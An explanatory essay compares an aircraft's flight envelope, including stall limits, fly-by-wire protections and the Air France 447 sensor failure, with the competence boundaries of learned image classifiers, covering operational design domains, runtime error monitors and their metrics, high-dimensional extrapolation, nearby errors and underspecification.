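# Competence envelopes for learned systems, compared with the flight envelope of an aircraft

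## What is a flight envelope, and how does an aircraft know where its edge is?

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, load, altitude and similar variables within which an aircraft can fly safely. Engineers calculate it during design, and test pilots confirm it in the air. On many modern airliners, computers keep the aircraft inside it.

A learned system is software that learns its behaviour from examples, such as a program that recognises objects in a camera image. Engineers would like such systems to have a competence envelope, a boundary within which people can rely on the outputs. They would also like a way to detect during operation that the system is near this boundary, so that a person or a simpler controller can take over in time. Whether a learned system can have such an envelope depends a good deal on what makes an aircraft's flight envelope work, which is mostly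 physics.

### Speed against load

Airbus describes the flight envelope as a set of operating limits beyond which the aircraft's controllability and structure may be at risk. Engineers usually draw it as a graph with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The load factor, n, is the lift from the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, and is expressed in g. It is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, because in the turn the wings have to both hold the aircraft up and pull it round.

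The left edge of the safe area is a curve, and it comes from the way wings stall. A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle, the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift, up to a critical angle at which the airflow breaks away from the wing and much of the lift disappears. The lift equation is

L = ½ ρ V² S C

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area, and C a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack until it reaches a maximum, Cₘₐₓ, at the critical angle. At any given speed, then, the greatest load factor the wings can produce is

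nₘₐₓ = ½ ρ V² S Cₘₐₓ / W

where W is the weight. Let Vₛ be the speed at which nₘₐₓ equals 1, which is the slowest speed at which the aircraft can hold level flight. Dividing the equation for V by the same equation for Vₛ cancels everything except the speeds:

nₘₐₓ = (V / Vₛ)²

Albright (2015), a pilot who writes about flight theory, gives an example from a 1963 US Air Force manual. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight can pull at most 4 g at 200 knots and 9 g at 300. If the pilot pulls harder, the wing stalls instead of producing more load. The stall speed at a load of n g is Vₛ√n, where Vₛ is the stall speed in level flight, so a steep turn can stall an aircraft at a speed that would be safe in straight flight.

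The air can supply those 4 g, but the airframe may not be able to bear them. The pilots' handbook from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists limits of 3.8 g for ordinary light aircraft and 6 g for acrobatic ones. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, gives the usual limits for large airliners as 2.5 g upwards and 1 g downwards. If the aircraft in the example were an airliner, its stall curve would meet the 2.5 g line at about 158 knots, so at 200 knots the structure would set the limit. Pilots call the speed where the two lines cross the manoeuvring speed. Below that speed, the wing stalls before a hard pull on the stick can overload it, while at higher speeds the same pull can bend the aircraft.

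The right edge is a maximum speed. The engineer Gratton explains in *Pushing the Envelope* how designers of light aircraft set it. They calculate the speed at which the wings would come off, apply a safety factor to get a diving speed that only test pilots approach, then apply another to get the speed that ordinary pilots must never exceed. For airliners at high altitude, the limit depends on the Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. The FAA gives the example of an early jet whose limit was 306 knots up to about 31,000 feet but 261 knots at 38,000 feet. Higher still, the maximum speed and the stall speed can meet at what pilots call the coffin corner, where they can't safely slow down or speed up.

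### How the computers watch the edge

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Sensors measure the angle of attack, speed and load throughout the flight, and the computers compare each measurement with a stored limit.

The Airbus A320 stores two limits for the angle of attack, according to the pilots' notes *A320 Flight Control Laws*. When the measured angle passes the lower limit, alpha-prot, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. The computers then hold the angle at alpha-prot if the pilot lets go of the stick, and let it rise as far as the upper limit, alpha-max, if the pilot pulls all the way back. A related function, alpha-floor, adds engine thrust when the angle gets too high.

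The other variables have similar limits. According to the FAA (2014), the computers on the larger A350 prevent the aircraft from pitching up more than 30 degrees, pitching down more than 15 degrees, or banking more than 67 degrees. An FAA proposal for the same aircraft says that a pilot who pushes the stick fully forward can somewhat exceed the maximum operating speed, but the aircraft settles 10 knots below its design diving speed and slows down again when the pilot releases the stick.

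Test pilots supply the stored numbers. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes how crews at low altitude first find the stalling angle in flight, then tune alpha-prot, alpha-max and the alpha-floor setting through a series of steady and abrupt manoeuvres. At high altitude, the limit depends on buffeting, a shaking caused by disturbed airflow. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) puts the limit at the angle where the shaking becomes bad enough to deter the crew, which gets smaller as the Mach number rises. Crews map this limit speed by speed with the protections disabled. Engineers then set the protection so that full back stick reaches only mild buffeting.

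Airbus puts the fall in loss-of-control accidents at 89 percent for the latest generation of airliners, which have these protections. That is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer airliners differ from older ones in many other ways, so the protections probably don't account for the whole fall. They also take away an option. Aircraft with mechanical controls let a pilot exceed the structural limits over much of the envelope, and the FAA notes that some pilots had come to count on this in extreme emergencies such as avoiding a collision.

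### What makes a physical envelope usable

Five properties do most of the work.

- There are few variables. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 list angle of attack, load factor, bank angle, pitch angle and speed.
- Instruments measure each of them in flight. Airspeed is an especially lucky case. The probe responds to ½ρV², which is the very term that appears in the lift equation, so (as Gratton points out) one diagram drawn in indicated airspeed can serve at every height. This holds for slow aircraft; the Mach effects above spoil it for fast ones.
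- The boundary comes from physics, and tests confirm it. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964) requires enough strength at each combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the boundary. There are infinitely many such combinations. Manufacturers can test some of them, and they can speak for the rest because the equations hold in between.
- Conditions change gradually near the edge. This is only partly a gift of nature. Buffeting does build up by degrees, but a stall, once it comes, is abrupt. Engineers therefore place the protection ahead of the stall, and the FAA requires that it come in smoothly.
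- The margin is known. An airframe must carry one and a half times its limit load without failing, and manufacturers load a complete airframe in a ground rig to prove it. The computers get a margin as well: under the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR, a gust or a sharp manoeuvre that carries a variable a little past its limit must not make the aircraft unsafe.

### When the edge moves

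Each diagram holds for one weight, one altitude and one setting of the flaps and landing gear. The manual for the Gulfstream G450 business jet gives a manoeuvring speed of 206 knots, but Albright calculated that with the flaps down and a landing weight of 50,000 pounds, the stall curve and the load limit cross at 139 knots.

Extra weight shrinks the envelope from two sides. Gratton gives the example of an ultralight built for 250 kg but loaded to 290 kg. The wings can still carry the same force, but that force is now less than 3.5 times the weight instead of 4 times, and the stall speed rises by 8 percent. The position of the load also matters. According to the FAA, an aircraft that recovers cleanly from a spin may not recover at all if its centre of gravity moves back by an inch or two.

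Ice changes the wing itself. NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* describes tests in which two minutes of clear ice could, in some instances, cut a wing's maximum lift by 25 to 30 percent and its critical angle by 8 degrees. By the formula above, a 30 percent loss raises the stall speed from 100 knots to about 120 and reduces the load the aircraft can pull at 200 knots from 4 g to 2.8 g. A stored angle that was safe for the clean wing may now lie beyond the stall, so SKYbrary's *Aerodynamic Effects of In-Flight Icing* warns pilots not to rely on stall warnings when there is ice on the airframe.

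Ice lowers the angle at which a wing stalls, and regulators and engineers deal with this in two ways. One is to set the limits in advance with enough margin for ice. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR require Airbus to verify that the limiter can handle the lower angle. The other is to update the limits during the flight. *Envelope Protection for In-Flight Ice Contamination* (Gingras, Barnhart and colleagues, 2010) presents a prototype that estimates the aircraft's aerodynamics as it flies and shows the pilot the reduced limits.

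Damage is harder to allow for because it can stay hidden. The FAA warns that habitual overloading weakens a structure in ways a preflight inspection may miss, and that the structure may then fail during a normal flight, well inside the published envelope.

Even for an undamaged, ice-free aircraft, the diagram leaves some things out. According to one passage in the FAA handbook, no combination of manoeuvre and gust can overload an aircraft below its manoeuvring speed. But according to a textbook from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, a strong enough gust still can, so designers draw a separate envelope for gusts. The textbook seems right, since the handbook's own definition of manoeuvring speed covers only a single movement of a single control in smooth air.

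Finally, the computers depend on their sensors. On 1 June 2009 ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 in cruise over the Atlantic. According to the French investigators, the BEA, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the measured airspeeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, the flight controls fell back to a mode called alternate law, and the crew made inputs that destabilised the flight path. In alternate law the angle-of-attack protection no longer works, though a stall warning still sounds. The BEA adds that the A330 does not show its pilots the angle of attack directly, and that the marker for the stall-warning threshold disappears from the speed scale once the computers reject the air data. Control returned to the crew while the aircraft was flying normally, because the computers had lost their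 measurements. The crew then had less information about the edge of the envelope than the computers had had a minute before.

### Learned models, monitors and their scores

Nobody can write an equation for what a cat looks like in pixels, so engineers who want a program to sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses start with a model. This is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, that takes in the pixel values of an image and produces a score for each label. The engineers collect training data, say 30,000 photographs that people have labelled, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers little by little until the right label tends to get the highest score. The result is a learned model, called a classifier because it chooses among labels, and it will give an answer whatever the image shows.

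Perhaps pet owners took most of the training photographs, by day, and there are more dogs than horses. A distribution describes such a source by giving the probability of each possible image. No one can write down the distribution for photographs as they could for a die, so engineers know it only through their sample. They usually keep some photographs out of training and test the model on them to estimate how often it is right on new pictures from the same source. This test gives much less information about how the model does on horses at night. People can also write down the conditions a system is meant for, called its operational design domain, but this is a verbal description, not a distribution.

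The contrast with the A350's five variables is stark. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no one of them means much alone. (Where a learned model steers a machine, engineers can still put limits on the machine's own speed and position.)

Most classifiers also give a confidence for their answer. The usual method raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each label's raw score and divides each result by the total. If the raw scores for cat, dog and horse are 4, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.84. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that this answer has an 84 percent chance of being right. The shares have to add up to one even when none of the labels fits, as with a photograph of a teapot.

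A monitor is a component that runs beside the model and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. The simplest kind rejects every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.7. Engineers test the monitor by running it with the model on images whose right answers they know. Suppose the model labels 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong, and the monitor rejects 120 answers, 60 of which are wrong. The monitor's recall is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. Its precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, 60 out of 120, or 50 percent. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor reject fewer answers, which cannot raise recall but usually raises precision.

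Both figures depend on what the engineers count as a true case, which here was a wrong answer. For a monitor meant to spot unfamiliar images, a true case would be an unfamiliar image, and the same flags could then produce quite different figures.

Recall and precision change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on choosing one. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen other case, with ties counting as half. Suppose the true cases are two wrong answers with suspicion scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and the other cases are three correct answers with scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and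 one correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how rare mistakes are. The monitor above flagged 60 of the 900 correct answers, or one in fifteen. If it were used on a better classifier that makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and it still caught 60 percent of mistakes and flagged one correct answer in fifteen, it would flag 6 wrong answers and 66 correct ones. Its precision would fall from 50 percent to 8 percent, even though its AUROC could be unchanged.

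## How do the operating conditions, the training data and the competence of a model differ?

An airliner's computers compare a handful of measurements with stored limits. For a learned system, three things might take the place of those limits: the conditions in which people intend it to work, the source of the examples it learned from, and the inputs on which it gives the right answer. These are not the same, even though engineers choose the examples to suit the conditions and then adjust the model until it gets most of the examples right. They can differ widely, for instance, in a program that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land.

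### Conditions that people write down

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "operational design domain", or ODD, to road vehicles. The standards body SAE International uses it in J3016, its classification of driving automation, for the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to operate safely. The ODD of a driverless taxi might be the streets of one city, by day or night, in any weather except snow.

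The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including any restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. The component consists of the learned model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs.

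In J3016 the ODD belongs to a whole driving system, but in EASA's scheme it belongs to one component. EASA calls the conditions for the surrounding system the operational domain. A landing system might have an operational domain that includes rain and darkness, because it also has radio instruments, while the ODD of its camera component covers only clear daylight. The component's ranges are usually the same as the system's or narrower. Engineers can narrow them to the conditions in which the model performs well enough, so an ODD can reflect test results as well as intent. In exceptional cases EASA allows a range wider than the system needs, because this can improve the model's performance.

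The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has since begun to write rules. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no person present. The proposal was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

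The written domain remains central to assurance. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that regulators ask applicants where that domain ends and what people should not use the system for.

### From ranges to data

The ODD that Dario and colleagues use for their runway detector covers cases where the runway has its usual painted markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible in the image, and it is clear daylight with no fog, rain or other bad weather. Six ranges define the approach cone.

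| Variable | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

A few lines of ordinary code can check these six ranges. An aircraft is inside the ODD if, for example, it is 2 nautical miles out, on a 3-degree descent path and 1 degree to the side of the centre line, with its wings level, its nose 4 degrees down and no yaw. If it then rolls to 12 degrees, it is outside the range for roll and therefore outside the ODD.

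The requirement of exactly one runway has less obvious effects. If an aircraft is lined up with one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart, then at 3 nautical miles it is only about 3 degrees off the centre line of the other runway, so it is inside both cones and outside the ODD. At 2 nautical miles the angle is almost 5 degrees, so the aircraft is inside only one cone and therefore inside the ODD. People who write an ODD have to work out such consequences, because the ranges alone don't make them obvious.

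Ranges may also depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy of an ODD, its list of variables and their ranges, from its ontology, the way the variables constrain each other. The paper's examples are a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather.

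The stall curve in a flight envelope limits an aircraft's load according to its speed. If an aircraft stalls at 100 knots in level flight, its wings can produce at most 1.5² = 2.25 g at 150 knots. An engineer who lists only separate ranges, such as speeds from 100 to 300 knots and loads from 1 to 4 g, would include the impossible combination of 150 knots and 4 g. The engineer needs the further rule n ≤ (V/100)², where n is the load in g and V is the speed in knots, to exclude it.

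A description of a learned component's operating conditions must also describe its data, because the model cannot learn requirements for conditions that its training examples miss. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) therefore characterises the operational design domain (ODD) through the data, using an aircraft's flight envelope as its example.

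EASA likewise tells developers to work out which data are nominal and which are exceptional, and it names several kinds of exception. In the usual sense of these terms, and with the same aircraft, they look like this:

- 200 knots and 2 g is nominal, well inside both ranges.
- 300 knots and 2 g is an edge case, with one variable at its limit.
- 300 knots and 4 g is a corner case, with both variables at their limits.
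- 100 knots and 4 g is an infeasible corner case. Each value is allowed, but the wings can't produce the combination.
- 320 knots is an outlier.
- A faulty reading of 180 knots, from an aircraft that is really flying at 220, is an inlier. It is false, but no check of ranges will catch it.

There are also novelties, which are data of a kind that the developers did not plan for.

Images make this harder. Developers can add variables that describe the image itself, and EASA mentions brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. It also accepts that some conditions "need a semantic approach", above all in computer vision. A satellite receiver and a few gyroscopes can show that an aircraft is inside the approach cone, but a person or a system has to interpret the image to check that a runway has its markings.

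There is also no standard format for writing these definitions down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA makes them central but gives developers no further guidance on them. The paper proposes a language of tables for writing them. Until regulators settle on a format like this, two competent teams could easily write different ODDs for the same component.

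### The source of the data and the set of right answers

A model's training distribution is the probability distribution from which its training examples are drawn. An input is in-distribution if it is drawn from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it isn't.

Whether an input comes from the training distribution depends on its source, not on whether anyone would find it strange. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on LARD, a public dataset whose training images are all synthetic, generated with Google Earth Studio. A photograph taken from a real cockpit on a perfect approach on a cloudless day is inside the ODD, but it does not come from the training distribution because its source is a real camera. The researchers left the real footage out of their tests to avoid having to adapt the model to it.

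The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular model is right. If f(x) is the model's answer for an input x, and y(x) is the true answer, then the model scope is

D(f) = { x : f(x) = y(x) }

A model's scope is easy to define for a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. It contains every photograph of one of these animals that the model labels correctly. Any other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS), even if it closely resembles the training data.

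A runway detector draws a box around the runway, and this box hardly ever matches the true one to the pixel, so engineers must decide how close a match has to be. They generally divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and count the prediction as correct if the ratio reaches some threshold. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,600 pixels and together cover 2,400, which gives a ratio of 0.67. This image is inside the model scope under the common threshold of 0.5, but outside it under the threshold of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues use because the task is safety-critical.

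The scope depends on the standard of correctness as well as on the model. It also usually changes when engineers retrain the model, even with the same ODD and data, because two training runs seldom produce exactly the same mistakes. Nobody can write the scope down in full, because that would require the true answer for every possible image, and a machine that could supply those answers would make the model unnecessary. Engineers can only sample the scope by testing the model on images whose answers they already know.

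### How the three overlap

Dario and colleagues draw the three as overlapping regions in the space of all possible images. The ODD is the largest and contains the other two, the in-distribution images and the model scope. These two overlap only partly, so the model scope includes some images that are out of distribution and leaves out some that are in distribution.

Four invented cases show what the regions of this picture contain.

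If an aircraft is 5 nautical miles from the runway, or fog covers the airfield, the image is outside the operational design domain (ODD), and the component should not be in use, whatever answer it would give.

For example, an aircraft makes a correct approach on a clear day to a pale concrete runway in pale desert. The image is inside the operational design domain (ODD), but the training images included no desert airfields, and the model fails to detect the runway.

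Another runway lies on a strip of land with sea on both sides. The training data contained nothing like it either, but its stripes and edges are sharp, and the model draws the box correctly. Machine-learning researchers call this success on unfamiliar data generalisation, and it is the reason people use learned models.

The final example is an image of an ordinary airport, from the same source as hundreds of training images. Even so, the model wrongly puts its box around a taxiway that runs beside the runway. Dario and colleagues remark that it is rarely possible to find out why such errors happen.

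They do offer one known cause, an adversarial attack, in which an attacker makes a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice but is calculated to mislead the model. This example doesn't fit very well, because an image altered on purpose did not come from the source of the training images. By the strict definition it is out-of-distribution, even though it looks just like an image that isn't. The taxiway is the better example because it involves no attacker.

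The drawing contains two deliberate simplifications. In principle, the training distribution and the ODD are independent, and either can extend beyond the other. Dario and colleagues put one inside the other because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified, as the safety authorities recommend. They also leave out any correct answers the model would give outside the ODD, because it should never receive images from there.

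The first simplification did not hold for their own dataset, LARD. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64 percent, were inside the ODD for the task. The other 4,344 showed runways from positions or angles that the ODD does not allow. The comparison covered only the six ranges of the approach cone, because the dataset has no record of weather or lighting. Checking the remaining conditions could only have lowered the share.

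The stray images may still have been useful, since, as EASA allows, examples from slightly beyond the working range may well improve a model. But a developer who judged the dataset's contents by its purpose would have been wrong about more than one image in three. Dario and colleagues removed the stray images so that one region would lie inside the other in their experiment, in which they ran three kinds of monitor beside the detector.

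The remaining images came from 27 runways. The researchers trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of the other five to check its progress. They split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the test images in the training set. After this clean-up, all the training data lay inside the ODD but covered little of it, because the ODD admits any runway in the world that has the usual markings and meets the other conditions.

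### A boundary that people can check

The ODD is the most like a flight envelope of the three candidates. Its variables are few, and instruments other than the camera can measure many of them. A satellite receiver gives the aircraft's position and an inertial sensor gives its attitude, so a fault in the camera doesn't spoil the check. The check happens before the model runs and doesn't depend on it. Most importantly, the rules are explicit. An inspector can read them, and Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify the code that applies them. No one can do that with the model scope, or with a training distribution, which exists only as a set of samples.

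An ODD is also useful well before the first flight. EASA treats it as the framework for selecting and preparing training data and for monitoring operational data. EASA also wants specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the ODD's variables, their ranges and their dependence on one another. Without a written domain, nobody can tell whether a dataset is incomplete, because there is nothing to compare it with.

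Dario and colleagues say that in most cases, developers use a learned model because they could not fully specify an operational domain. But EASA calls a "correct and complete definition of the ODD" a prerequisite for good enough data. If both are right, the method requires a full specification in most of the cases where developers chose a learned model because they couldn't write one.

One reasonable reply to this objection is that engineers can specify the conditions of a task without specifying how to do it. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, but engineers can require that the aircraft be within 3 nautical miles of one, in daylight. The objection is therefore much weaker for distance, angle and time of day than for the contents of the image.

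In a flight envelope, speed and load largely determine whether the wing stalls, for a given weight and configuration. The six numbers of the approach cone are less informative about whether the model is right, because that depends on the contents of the picture. They don't specify the colour of the ground, the shadows, the roads alongside or the state of the paint, any of which might cause an error. An aircraft can therefore satisfy all six ranges while the model draws its box around a taxiway. Checking the ODD is useful for confirming that the component is being used as intended, but it gives less assurance that the model is right than an angle of attack below its limit gives that the wing is not stalled.

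Driverless cars have shown the same gap on public roads. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled its software over its cars' behavior around school buses. Waymo offers rides in Atlanta, and school buses are a normal part of traffic there, so a check of place and time of day would not have detected a problem.

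EASA requires more than a well-written operational design domain. Under its 2024 concept paper, developers must also plan to monitor the component's performance and detect out-of-distribution inputs. For aircraft, EASA said it would at first accept a learned component only if no part of it was assigned to either of the two most critical assurance levels.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a way to recover an ODD from records of operation if experts can't write a complete one in advance. They argue that the ranges of single variables are often obvious, but that the relations between variables can be almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when those relations depend on something as complicated as the weather.

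The simplest way to turn records into a region is to plot each one as a point and take the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Christensen and colleagues reject this method because the hull can include conditions outside the true domain. For example, the aircraft described above can just reach 1 g at 100 knots and 4 g at 200 knots. A hull containing those two points also contains the point halfway between them, 150 knots and 2.5 g, which is beyond the stall limit of 2.25 g at that speed.

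Their own method gives each recorded point a small hill of influence, called a kernel. The height of the hill at a new point x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance from x to record i, measured in units of that hill's width. The height is 1 at the record itself, 0.61 one width away and 0.14 two widths away. The widths come from the distances between neighbouring records, so no one has to set them by hand. A second formula combines all N hills into a single score between 0 and 1:

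α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A point one width from each of two records, and far from all the others, scores 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. A point two widths from its only nearby record scores 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the first point would be inside the ODD and the second outside.

In practice, the developers set the threshold using records they held back. They decide what share of genuine operating conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and a statistical procedure calculates the matching threshold. If they also have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the domain, the program finds any that score too high and repeatedly narrows the hill that contributes most to the score, until every such example is safely outside.

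Unlike the rubber band, the resulting boundary can follow curves and leave holes. The same records also give the same region, whatever order they arrive in. Christensen and colleagues avoid using a neural network to draw the boundary because a learned boundary would need its own safety evidence, including another ODD.

The approach seems most useful for finding relations among variables that experts have already chosen, and developers can update the region as new records come in. It is less convincing as a replacement for the experts, because someone still has to decide which records count as acceptable operation. EASA also wants developers to use the ODD to judge whether their data are complete, and an ODD derived from those data can't serve as an independent standard. If developers had derived one from all 12,212 runway images, treating each as acceptable, the region would have expanded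 to include most of the 4,344 images that the written ODD excludes. It would also have placed no limit on fog, because the images have no record of the weather.

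## Does competence form a region that could be drawn in advance?

Every learned model gets some set of inputs right, but that set may not have a shape anyone could describe. To draw an envelope, engineers would have to test the model on a limited number of inputs and infer where else it can be trusted. An aircraft manufacturer can use the lift equation to predict what happens between its test points, but nobody has such an equation for a learned model, and the gaps between tests are much harder to fill when inputs have many dimensions.

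### Between the known examples

A few dozen training examples can surround almost every case of interest when there are two variables, such as speed and load, but almost none when there are thousands. This limits the use of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the examples, as a boundary between where a model works well and where it works badly.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each made of 3,072 independent numbers, which is how many a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains. The first number of a new example has a 999 in 1,001 chance of falling between the smallest and largest values in the training data. The chance that all 3,072 numbers do so is

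(999/1001)³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. The hull is stricter still, because the new example must not be more extreme than the training examples in any direction, including directions that mix several inputs.

Collecting more examples is a slow way to bring new points inside their convex hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

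New data can fall outside the hull even when all the data lie on a thin, simple surface. Balestriero and colleagues simulated points along a single winding curve and found that the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. This matters for photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to match, so photographs may occupy such a surface within the space of all images.

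They then used a trained network to summarise each photograph in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, in 512 numbers. When they compared photographs on 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

When all the pixels are used, nearly every test image lies outside the hull, but good classifiers label most of them correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do.

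Distance from the hull might still be informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) confirms that test images fall outside the hull even when 64 numbers describe each image, but calls this extrapolation "significant yet limited". If ordinary images lie just outside the hull, engineers could perhaps draw the boundary further out, but this would work only if the images the system gets wrong lay further from the hull than ordinary images do.

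### How far away is the nearest error?

An airliner in level flight at 1 g has a margin of 1.5 g before its 2.5 g limit. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate a similar margin for a classifier. That margin is very small compared with the distances between inputs.

Suppose a model's input is 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, and that a flat boundary separates these from the rest. Whether the model is wrong then depends only on the input's position along the line at right angles to the boundary. Positions along any line through this space follow the same bell curve, and 1 percent of a bell curve lies beyond 2.33, so the boundary is about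 2.33 units from the centre. The median input is at 0 along this line, so it is the same distance from the nearest error.

Two random inputs are about 78 units apart. The difference between two independent standard normal numbers has a variance of 2, so the squared distance between the inputs is about 2 × 3,072 = 6,144. A typical input is therefore more than 30 times closer to an error than to another typical input. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 numbers, changing each by 0.04 units is enough to cross it.

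The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given error rate, no boundary gives a larger median distance than a flat one. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, would only double that distance, to about 4.75 units.

This is a problem for drawing an envelope by accepting every input close enough to a known example. In the same setting, even with 50,000 training examples, the nearest one to a new input would typically be about 75 units away. To avoid rejecting nearly everything, the engineers would have to accept inputs at that distance, which is much farther than the nearest errors.

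Photographs don't follow a bell curve in this way, so Ford and colleagues applied the argument to random noise instead. They took a correctly classified image and added noise with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1 to each of its 3,072 numbers. A typical noisy copy is then 5.54 units from the original. If the model gets 1 percent of the copies wrong, the formula for a flat boundary puts the nearest error only 0.23 units from the original.

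The researchers searched for real errors near images in several networks, and most were about as far away as the formula predicts. One network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246 units, and a search found one at 0.189. In a network trained to resist small malicious changes, errors were farther from the images than the formula predicts, but still close.

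Errors can be close to an input and still be rare. In the example with 3,072 numbers, a step of 2.33 units in a random direction typically moves the input only about 0.04 units towards the boundary or away from it. Someone has to search for the right direction to reach such errors, so their closeness matters most when there is an attacker.

Ordinary image processing can still reduce a network's accuracy. One network in the study, trained on noisy images, labeled 57 percent of heavily noisy photographs correctly. After standard JPEG compression, a change people can hardly see, it labeled only 10 percent correctly. Pilots usually feel buffeting before a stall, but a person looking at those images would have had no warning that the network was about to fail.

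### Equal scores, different mistakes

Aircraft of the same type have practically the same flight envelope because they have the same shape and structure, so manufacturers don't repeat the whole flight-test programme for every aircraft they build. But models with the same design and training data can make quite different mistakes, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's adjustable numbers. A number called the random seed fixes these choices.

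D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They all scored about 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 16 percent of those images, and on 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

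Two networks that give different answers may both be wrong, so their scopes may differ by less than these figures suggest. Still, there are signs of real differences on heavily pixelated images, where the average score was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation between networks was 2.4 points, about twenty times that on ordinary images. A network's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

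The researchers call this underspecification. Many models fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The researchers also found this in medical systems, including ten models for detecting eye disease that differed only in how part of their training began. The models' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test images. In one pair, the two models' confidence was about equally reliable for every familiar camera, but its reliability clearly differed between them for the new one.

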